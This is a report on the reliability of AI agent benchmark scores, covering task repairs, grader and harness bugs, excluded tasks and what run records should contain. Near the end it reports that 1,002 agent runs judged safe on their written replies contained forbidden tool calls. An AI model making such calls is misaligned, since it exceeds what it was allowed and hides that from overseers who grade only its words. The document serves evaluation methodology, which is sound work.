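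Human repairs can introduce new problems. In BIXBench, a biology benchmark, an expert reviewer added a rule that one answer must be a decimal, not a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. The reviewers also missed that a reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error that all five auditing models detected.

### OSWorld: repairs to a moving target

OSWorld is the best-known case of a repaired agent benchmark, but it gives much weaker evidence about the size of a repair's effect. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a real computer desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or finding a rental car online. The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, and people completed 72.36%.

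XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, spent more than 400 person-hours checking it before release, but still collected about 300 problems over the next 15 months. Some arose because websites began to block automated visitors, changed their layout or removed a feature that a task needed. Speedtest.net, for example, stopped offering the data export that one task required. Other tasks failed because of timing. One setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor in a document, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. In other tasks, the designers had overlooked valid solutions. They had marked a request to change a code editor's background as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension.

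Most people who found faults had no reason to report them. According to XLANG Lab, users ended up with their own versions of the environment, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. Two published OSWorld scores could therefore have come from different tests even before the official repair.

About ten people spent roughly two months on the repair, and XLANG Lab released the result in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. The repaired tasks replaced the old ones in the same repository. The team says it mainly changed graders, to keep scores continuous, and changed instructions only when it had to. But it also replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek, moved booking dates, adjusted delays and rewrote some ambiguous requests. Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions as well as most of the graders, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description. Either way, regrading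 old output wouldn't be enough, and XLANG Lab asked users to compare new results only with other OSWorld-Verified results.

XLANG Lab reran several agents, and the best, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%. The lab's announcement doesn't pair the new scores with the same agents' scores on the old tasks, so it can't show how much the repair changed them. The lab also put CoACT-1 at 84.4% of human performance, which is 60.76 divided by the original human score of about 72. This compares an agent on repaired tasks with people on unrepaired ones. If faulty tasks also lowered the human score, people would do better on the repaired version, and the agent's relative score would be lower.

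The benchmark kept changing after the repair. By the time Epoch AI reviewed it, when the best agents scored almost 70%, maintainers had changed the instructions for about another 10% of the tasks, or some 36 tasks. If every change had turned an impossible task into an easy one, scores would have risen by 10 points without any improvement in agents. The actual effect was probably much smaller, but nobody can determine it from the published scores.

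Epoch AI also estimated that about 10% of the tasks depend on live internet data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel for the coming weekend on TripAdvisor, and the grader checks for particular elements at exact positions in the page's code. A redesign of the site would make the task impossible. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, including graders that are too strict or too lax. The grader for a car-rental task requires pickup at noon, which the instructions never mention. The grader for a task to zoom out "a little bit" accepts any reduction, even one that makes the spreadsheet unreadable. These percentages are approximate because one reviewer classified all the tasks and a second checked only a random sample.

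Even the number of tasks varies. Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive and often fail during setup, so Xie and colleagues accept results on either 369 or 361 tasks and ask people to state which they used. An agent that passes 300 of the 361 scores 83.1%, but on the full set it would score between 81.3% and 83.5%, depending on the other eight. Anyone with task-by-task results can avoid this by dropping the eight tasks from both sets of results being compared. OSWorld 2.0 later adopted fixed releases, which prevent this kind of unannounced change.

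### Running older models again

A developer can also repair its own harness while the benchmark keeps its name. Steel.dev reports that Anthropic first published a score of 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified for its model Claude Mythos Preview, then replaced it with 85.4% from a revised harness. The revision fixed a tool for zooming in on the screen and changed the limit on tokens per turn. The score rose by 5.8 points, equal to 21 of the 361 tasks, with no change to the model. Because the token limit also changed, and the benchmark's own tasks may have changed between the two tests, the rise can't be attributed to the zoom tool alone.

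In the same table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 78.5% because Anthropic retested it with the revised harness, while Claude Opus 4.6's score of 72.7% comes from an older test. The 5.8-point gap equals Mythos Preview's gain from the revision. Sonnet's apparent lead could therefore come entirely from the harness, although Opus might have gained more or less than Mythos Preview did.

The revised harness doesn't seem to produce unusually high scores compared with official tests. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5 as 85.0%, averaged over five runs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' official results, lists the same model at 86.0% from a single run. Chance could easily explain the 1-point difference.

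Anthropic also retested older models when it changed its safety tests for Mythos Preview. It added requests about illegal and controlled substances to a test of how often models respond harmlessly to harmful requests. Mythos Preview responded harmlessly 97.84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 99.27%. Almost the whole gap came from the new category, where Mythos Preview responded inappropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Anthropic ran both models on the new test, so the gap is evidence of a difference between them. Anthropic warns that the older models' results may differ from those in its earlier reports because the tests changed.

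METR, which evaluates AI systems, faced a similar problem in 2026 when it changed both its tasks and the software that runs them. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Re-estimating earlier models' horizons after the change puts old and new models on one scale. But the new tasks and the new software can both affect how much a model's horizon changes. To separate their effects, an evaluator would have to run the old tasks in the new software.

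### WebArena Verified: a grader that works offline

*WebArena Verified* repairs WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, but keeps the same sites. It audits all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces a grader that often just searched the agent's answer for expected text. For one baseline agent, the repair reduced false negatives (correct runs that the grader fails) by about 11%.

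The effect on the score depends on whether the 11% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. Suppose an agent does 400 tasks correctly and the old grader rejects 100 of them. If the number of false negatives falls by 11%, the agent gains 11 tasks, or 1.4 points. If the rate falls by 11 percentage points, from 25% to 14%, it gains 44 tasks, or 5.4 points. A result from one agent also can't show whether the repair helps all agents equally. *WebArena Verified* is therefore evidence that the old grader was too strict, but it can't be used to correct old leaderboard scores. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has a somewhat broader design. People review all 165 tasks of a smaller version and count false negatives for GPT-5.5 in four matched settings.

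The repair can lower a score as well as raise it, because the new grader is stricter in some respects. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that should look up some data but only opens the right page. The old grader passed it, but the new one requires the agent to state what kind of task it performed and return the data.

Agents now have to answer in a fixed format, and the software records all traffic between the browser and the website. The new grader needs both, and old runs may lack them. Maintainers can regrade a run that has both without starting the websites. Each result also includes the task's revision number and checksums of the grader and the data, so a reader can tell whether two results came from the same grader.

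The name of a subset is less reliable. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* says its Hard subset has 137 tasks, which matches its statement that the subset cuts the cost of testing by 83%. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* lists 258, and its counts for the individual websites add up to that number. The subset has evidently changed, so a score on "WebArena Verified Hard" means little unless the evaluator says which version they used.

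Even the repaired benchmark depends on outside files. *Web$hell* (2026) could test agents on only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was no longer available to download. The missing tasks could change a score by at most 2.8 points, and probably by much less.

### Leaderboards without the flagged tasks

An auditor can also remove faulty tasks, rather than repair them, and recalculate all scores from the stored results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did this for several public leaderboards in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their auditor, based on Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's files and the records of earlier runs. It classified a fault as major if the instructions made it almost impossible to work out what would pass, or if the tests measured something else. For example, in a Terminal-Bench 2 task about installing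 Windows 3.11 in an emulator, the test checks for a control connection at a file path that is missing from the instructions. A fault was minor if a skilled developer could work around it with some effort.

The table gives the results for the 15 highest-ranked agents after each removal.

| Benchmark | Faults removed | Gain in points | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Major | 4.1 to 5.3 | 4 places |
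| SWE-bench Verified | Major and minor | 10.7 to 13.2 | 8 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major | 3.1 to 9.3 | 5 places |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Major and minor | 5.7 to 14.8 | 7 places |

The leader stayed first in all four cases. Lower-ranked agents changed places, but the score differences between them are small. On SWE-bench Verified without any flagged tasks, the agents in places 7 to 15 are within half a point of one another, or about two tasks, so one failure can drop an agent several places.

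The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 are larger. ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 was originally 4.5 points ahead of Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex. Without the major faults its lead is 1.1 points, and without any flagged tasks it is 1.3 points behind. ForgeCode evidently did unusually well on the flagged tasks. It may be better at guessing what unclear instructions mean, or its developers may have tuned it to these tasks, but the scores alone don't show which. Each score is uncertain by several points, so chance could also explain part of the change.

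Removing any set of difficult tasks raises the average score, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, deleting ten sound tasks that it failed raises its score to about 56%. Showing that tasks are faulty requires checking the tasks themselves. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major faults that the auditor reported in SWE-bench Verified. The auditor also found 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had identified independently, or 17 with partial matches. It is therefore fairly precise on SWE-bench Verified but misses many real faults.

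The results for major faults are the better guide, because a task with a minor fault may legitimately test whether an agent can fill in missing details, as Zanoli and colleagues assumed when they kept their ambiguous columns. Removing a task also can't show how an agent would do on a repaired version. To find that out, the maintainers would have to state the missing file path in the instructions and rerun the agents, much as they did for the 28 tasks they fixed in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

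When Wang and colleagues removed tasks judged to have major faults from SWE-bench Verified, one agent's score rose from 74.8% (374 of 500 tasks) to 80.0%. The agent can't have passed more than 374 of the remaining tasks, so the researchers must have removed at least 33. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in September 2026, failing only 15 of the 500, so it must have passed at least 18 of the removed tasks. The auditor may have been wrong about some of these, and some tests may have been too easy to pass. Otherwise, the model guessed requirements that weren't in the instructions or had seen the public solutions during training, in which case a pass isn't clear evidence of programming ability.

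### Whether to leave a known error in place

Leaving a known error in a benchmark keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but the scores remain wrong. An error that makes every agent fail a task doesn't change the ranking, but a hidden requirement favors agents that happen to guess it. The unequal gains on ELT-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2 suggest that many real errors affect some agents more than others.

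Errors also matter more as scores rise. When the best agent on OSWorld scored 12%, a few dozen faulty tasks could hardly hide the difference between a good agent and a poor one. By August 2026, the leading agent in Yutori's table scored 90.2%, so it failed about 35 tasks, roughly the number Epoch AI had earlier judged seriously faulty. Maintainers may have repaired some of those since then, but differences between the top agents could now depend largely on tasks whose grading is in dispute.

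When the grader has errors, maintainers can mostly avoid choosing between the old and corrected versions by scoring the same saved output with both and publishing both results. The old score can be compared with earlier results, and the new one is the better measurement. Deleting a faulty task is just as easy if the leaderboard has kept results for each task. The main danger is selective deletion. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could exclude flagged tasks to inflate a score, so the list of excluded tasks should be the same for every agent and public before anyone uses it to claim a lead.

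Corrections to instructions or environments are harder to handle because they require new runs. Some evaluators drop the benchmark instead. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of unreliable grading.

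## Audits of published leaderboards and run records

Even a sound benchmark produces wrong scores if the software that runs it misapplies the rules. These mistakes are hard to notice because a failed run and an ungraded run both usually appear as a zero. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) looked for them by recomputing published results from saved files, without running any agents or calling any models.

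The audit covered two leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the leaderboard for τ²-bench. HAL's shared software was meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), HAL's developers validated that software with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench and τ²-bench, links leaderboard entries to complete recordings of the runs. An outsider could check both leaderboards because the projects publish far more than a table of scores.

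### Costs counted twice

HAL lists the cost of each agent's model calls. Its logging software can record one call as two nested entries, called *spans*. The outer span covers the call to a wrapper library, which sits between the harness and the model's provider, and the inner span covers the wrapper's request to the provider. Both contain the same token count. HAL added up every span, so it counted the cost of these calls twice.

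Whether a call had two spans depended on how the harness reached the provider, so the error affected only some agents. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly twice the correct token count and 46 had the correct count. Liu matched 94 leaderboard rows to their logs and found a doubled cost in 44. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, all ten runs with the simplest harness had correct costs, but most runs with the other two harnesses had about double the correct cost.

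HAL doubled some costs but not others, which distorts comparisons between agents. Its leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort for $149.98, twice the real cost of $74.99. It listed the same model and harness without high effort for $69.78. If that second figure is correct, high effort cost 7% more, not more than twice as much as the listed costs imply. If it was doubled too, the listed ratio was about right. The table does not show whether it was doubled.

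### The harness that HAL graded half the time

HAL ran the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two harnesses. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the HAL Generalist was designed to work on any benchmark. For some models, scores appeared to differ widely between the two. On the leaderboard, o4-mini at high effort ranked first with 56% under Tool-Calling and near the bottom with 18% under the Generalist.

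Liu compared nine models that had run under both harnesses, using the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy in customer service.

Most of that gap came from how the Generalist ended conversations. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. When the Generalist judged a task complete, it sent the customer one closing message and exited. The customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so grading never started and HAL recorded the run as a failure. HAL graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

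Liu graded the rest by replaying each agent's own tool calls in a clean copy of the environment and applying τ-bench's original rule. The Generalist's success rate over all its runs rose from 30% to 43%. The table gives the rates for the nine models, with a simple average in the last row.

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
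| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Average | 39% | 25% | 39% |

The 13-point gap becomes a tie. Liu pooled all the runs, which could mislead if some models had more runs under one harness than the other, but the simple average gives the same result. No single correction would have worked for every model, because the Generalist gained 7 points with GPT-4.1 and 20 with o4-mini.

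The regraded scores don't show that the two harnesses are equally good. The Generalist remains behind for seven of the nine models, although most of those gaps are small and each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist runs. Most of its gain came from tasks that require looking something up but not changing the database. τ-bench passes such a run if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass too. On tasks that require a change, the success rate rose by less, from 28% to 33%. That smaller rise is more convincing evidence that HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures, because all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change.

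According to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Regrading under the original rule leaves these problems in place and applies the wrong keys to more runs.

### Grader actions in the agent's record

HAL's saved recordings also contain actions that the agent never took. τ-bench's environment adds every executed action to a list. The grader runs the reference solution in the agent's own environment, so the reference actions go onto the same list, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Running the reference solution in the agent's environment also caused the database error that Chen found.

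Liu separated the agent's actions from the grader's by comparing the list of actions in each record with the tool calls in the model's logged output. Of 2,334 airline records, 68% contained grader actions. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution. Anyone who used these records to train a model or count how many steps agents need would partly be using the grader's actions.

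Deleting the end of each list doesn't solve the problem. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran before the harness added its closing message, so the reference actions ended up in the middle of the list. Liu at first looked for grader actions only at the end of a record and so misclassified 73 Generalist runs as ungraded, an error Liu later corrected publicly. In Liu's final analysis, rerunning the grader at the recorded end of each graded run reproduced all 1,951 recorded results.

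### When regrading is a new measurement

τ²-bench provides a command for regrading saved runs, and Liu used it on public recordings with four builds of the software. The results show that regraded scores can change for quite different reasons.

Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of the banking tasks. The maintainers announced the change, warned that scores from before and after weren't comparable, and published both sets. Liu found that no pass had become a failure. But the correction reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A correct and well-documented fix can therefore change a ranking, because the old fault had affected some agents more than others.

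Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the task fixes but not their effect on comparability. When Liu regraded four older files, the verdict changed for 77 of 800 runs, some in each direction. The models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The new criteria may well be better, but it is risky to compare a regraded file with one that still has its old verdicts, because the benchmark and the runs look the same in both.

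The telecom scores changed because of a bug in the regrading command. Some telecom runs use a solo mode, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools returned "not found". The command printed a warning for each call but raised no error and still reported a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 99% to 17%. A file with the recognized agent name kept its recorded score, which points to the name check as the cause.

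Maintainers can catch such a fault by first regrading runs that the change shouldn't affect. If those verdicts change, something is wrong with the replay. Liu also suggests that the command stop when too many replayed tool calls return a different reply from the original. That would have stopped the telecom regrade, but it wouldn't have flagged the airline changes, where the replay worked and only the criteria differed. To spot changes like those, readers need a list of the verdicts that changed.

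Two graders can also score the same run differently when both work as intended. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) applied different graders to the same saved τ-bench runs. One compared the final database with the expected one, while others compared the agent's tool calls with the reference calls. Changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval and GPQA, where each answer is a single program or choice, different ways of extracting and checking answers moved scores by 1 point or less. This is consistent with agent runs leaving more room for disagreement about what counts as success.

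### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. In the notices, the team explains that some costs are too high, describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that isn't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and tells users to remove the reference actions from the recordings. The saved files and published scores did not change, and people who had already downloaded the files won't see the notices. Liu therefore recommends including a list of known errors in the dataset.

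As of November 3, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports. A volunteer had written a fix for the name check, but nobody had merged it. The τ²-bench leaderboard does show release 2.0.0 results on a separate tab from the 1.x results, with a warning not to compare the two sets.

Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many benchmarks wait for a signal before grading, log calls in layers and revise their graders. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to establish how common such errors are. The airline regrade also has some error. On Generalist runs that HAL had graded, replaying the agent's actions reproduced the recorded result 84% of the time, compared with 97% for Tool-Calling. Nearly all the mismatches were runs recorded as passes that failed on replay, so the Generalist's corrected score is more likely too low than too high.

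### Missing runs and excluded tasks

The denominator of a success rate can change too. When an agent crashes, runs out of time or submits nothing, the scoring software either counts that run as a failure or leaves it out. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories that compute scores for agents and language models. None reported its main score together with the number of runs that had failed to finish, hit an error or never started.

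The audit grouped the repositories by how badly they could mislead a reader. In 11, failures could change the main score without any sign. In 31, the code dropped or converted failures without a visible count, and in 9 it logged them away from the score. One repository is in two groups because its tests handle failures in different ways. WebArena's original code, for example, logs a crashed task, then averages only the tasks that produced a score.

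The finding shows what the software reports but not how often its scores are wrong, since leaving out the count does no harm if every run finishes. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories by category rather than at random, and many of the repositories train models instead of running benchmarks.

The effect of missing solutions on scores could be measured in one case, where two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o had submitted results for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent had no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless had none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. Counting them as failures is usually right, because an agent that submits nothing hasn't repaired the program, and leaving them out rewards an agent for giving up on hard tasks. The exception is a run that the evaluator's equipment interrupted,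 so the record needs to include a reason for each missing result.

Leaving out tasks before any agent runs is less open to abuse, because the list can be the same for every agent, but it still makes scores from different organizations hard to compare. In its announcement of GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified but said it had omitted 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions couldn't run on its infrastructure. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports 74.9% on 477 problems, again omitting 23. On all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between about 71% and 76%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved, so a competitor with 73% on the full set could have been ahead or behind.

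Other organizations used different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI used 484. Four scores labeled "SWE-bench Verified" could therefore have four different denominators. As with OSWorld's 361 or 369 tasks, models should be compared only on the tasks they all attempted.

SWE-bench Verified was created partly because of problems with the test environment. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version, and that experts reviewed 1,699 problems to select the 500 in Verified. Several organizations still couldn't run some of the selected problems reliably. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark, so its 477-task scores now mainly risk misleading people who compare new models with old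 announcements.

### What benchmark papers disclose

A reader can make these corrections only if the evaluator publishes the necessary details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve papers on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and the other four introduced older question-and-answer or short programming tests.

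| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings and date of the runs | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight identified its environment by a *digest*, a hash of the software image's contents. Some instead gave a name such as "latest", which the image's maintainers can later attach to different contents.

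One auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think another auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move their average by only about 0.04, so borderline decisions probably don't explain the gap of 0.28. The paper partly attributes the gap to the harness field, which applies only to agents, but removing that field would lower the agent average to 0.36. The results also contain a small inconsistency, because the text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for the first field, while the table of scores gives AgentBench 1.

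Twelve papers are a small sample, and a paper that introduces a benchmark differs from a report of a new result on it. The SWE-bench paper, for example, tested models without an agent harness, so the auditor had to decide whether the harness field was missing or not applicable. A low audit score doesn't mean that anyone ran the evaluation badly. *Evaluation Cards* describes a much larger project that applies a reporting format, including an indicator of whether scores are comparable, to 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks. It also found systematic gaps in reporting.

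### What a run record should contain

Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the record of each run along with the rule that turned it into a score, and list anything the score leaves out. Their proposal, Liu's checks and the fields that Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored overlap a good deal. For deciding what to do with an old result, these are the most useful items:

| Item in the record | Why a reader needs it |
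|---|---|
| Scenario version and hashes of its files | To confirm that both agents had the same task, data and stubs |
| Environment digest, limits and hardware | To find differences that the task files don't show |
| Harness version, model name, settings and date | To identify the agent, since a provider may change the model behind a name |
| Grader build | To find out whether the same rule produced both scores |
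| Runs started, finished, graded and excluded, with reasons | To recover the denominator |
| Tool calls and replies, each marked as coming from the agent, simulated user or grader | To replay a run without including the grader's actions |
| Final files, database and outside logs | To regrade the run |
| Tokens and cost, with each call counted once | To compare what the agents spent |

Complete records also let researchers investigate questions that nobody asked when the agents were first tested. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed 4,855 published results in which the agent's written reply had been judged safe. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call. They could not have found these calls if the records had contained only the replies and their safety scores.

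Some evaluators can't publish everything, because recordings may contain private data or reveal the answers to future test takers. They can still publish the counts, hashes and grader build, which are short and reveal very little. Readers can then tell when a regrade is necessary, even if only the evaluator can do it.

### A worked check of two records

Suppose two agents have each run the airline refund scenario 100 times. Agent A ran in June and agent B in September. The leaderboard gives A 60% and B 55%, both under version 2.1. These are the relevant parts of their records:

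| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Hash of instructions, database, stub, simulated customer and limits | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Environment digest and hardware | same as B | same as A |
| Grader build | 14 | 15 |
| Runs graded | 98 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Runs passed | 60 | 55 |
| Reason for ungraded runs | The payment stub crashed | The harness exited before the customer ended the conversation |
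| Saved output | Database, payment log, tool calls | Database, payment log, tool calls |

The reader should first compare everything that could have affected the agents' work. The hashes, digests and hardware match, so there is no general need to rerun either agent. A rerun would have been necessary if the database or a stub had differed.

A and B were graded with different builds of the grader. B's build, 15, also fails a run if the payment log contains a duplicate refund request, so A's 60 passes met a weaker standard than B's 55. The maintainers forgot to change the version number when they added this check.

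A second problem is that the leaderboard counted B's 30 ungraded runs as failures. B's true pass rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. Dividing the 55 passes by the 70 graded runs gives 79%, which is right only if the ungraded runs would have passed at the same rate. That can't be assumed, because B's harness may exit early on particular kinds of conversation.

The evaluator can now choose a remedy for each group of runs:

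| Runs | Remedy | Passes under build 15 |
|---|---|---|
| B's 70 graded runs | Reuse the results | 55 |
| B's 30 ungraded runs | Grade the saved output | 12 |
| A's 98 graded runs | Regrade the saved output | 54 |
| A's 2 interrupted runs | Rerun the agent | 1 |

Rerunning only A's two interrupted runs is fair if the stub crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If A caused the crashes by flooding the stub with requests, those runs should count as failures.

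Before trusting the regrade, the evaluator should apply build 15 to the saved output of B's 70 graded runs and confirm that it reproduces all 70 results. A's regrade can also be checked, because build 15 only adds a requirement and so cannot turn a failure into a pass. In A's regrade, it fails six runs that sent a duplicate request and passes none that had previously failed.

A now has 55 passes and B has 67, so B leads by 12 points instead of trailing by 5. With 100 runs each, the 95% interval for B's lead is about −1 to 25 points. The records are good enough to reject A's published lead, but showing that B is better at this task would take more runs.

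How to score B's 30 newly graded runs also depends on whether the rules let an agent exit before the customer leaves. These runs were graded on the state of the database when the harness exited, and if the customer had another request, B never received it. An evaluator comparing finished agents might accept the early exit as part of how B works and grade the database as B left it. If the scenario requires the agent to stay until the customer leaves, the evaluator can count the 30 runs as failures or fix the connection between the harness and the benchmark. An evaluator who fixes the connection must then rerun B on all 100 runs, because repeating only those that ended early would bias the result.

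Without A's saved payment log, the evaluator could not regrade A under build 15. If build 14 still works, the evaluator could instead use it to grade all of B's saved output and publish a comparison under the old rule. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to run A again.
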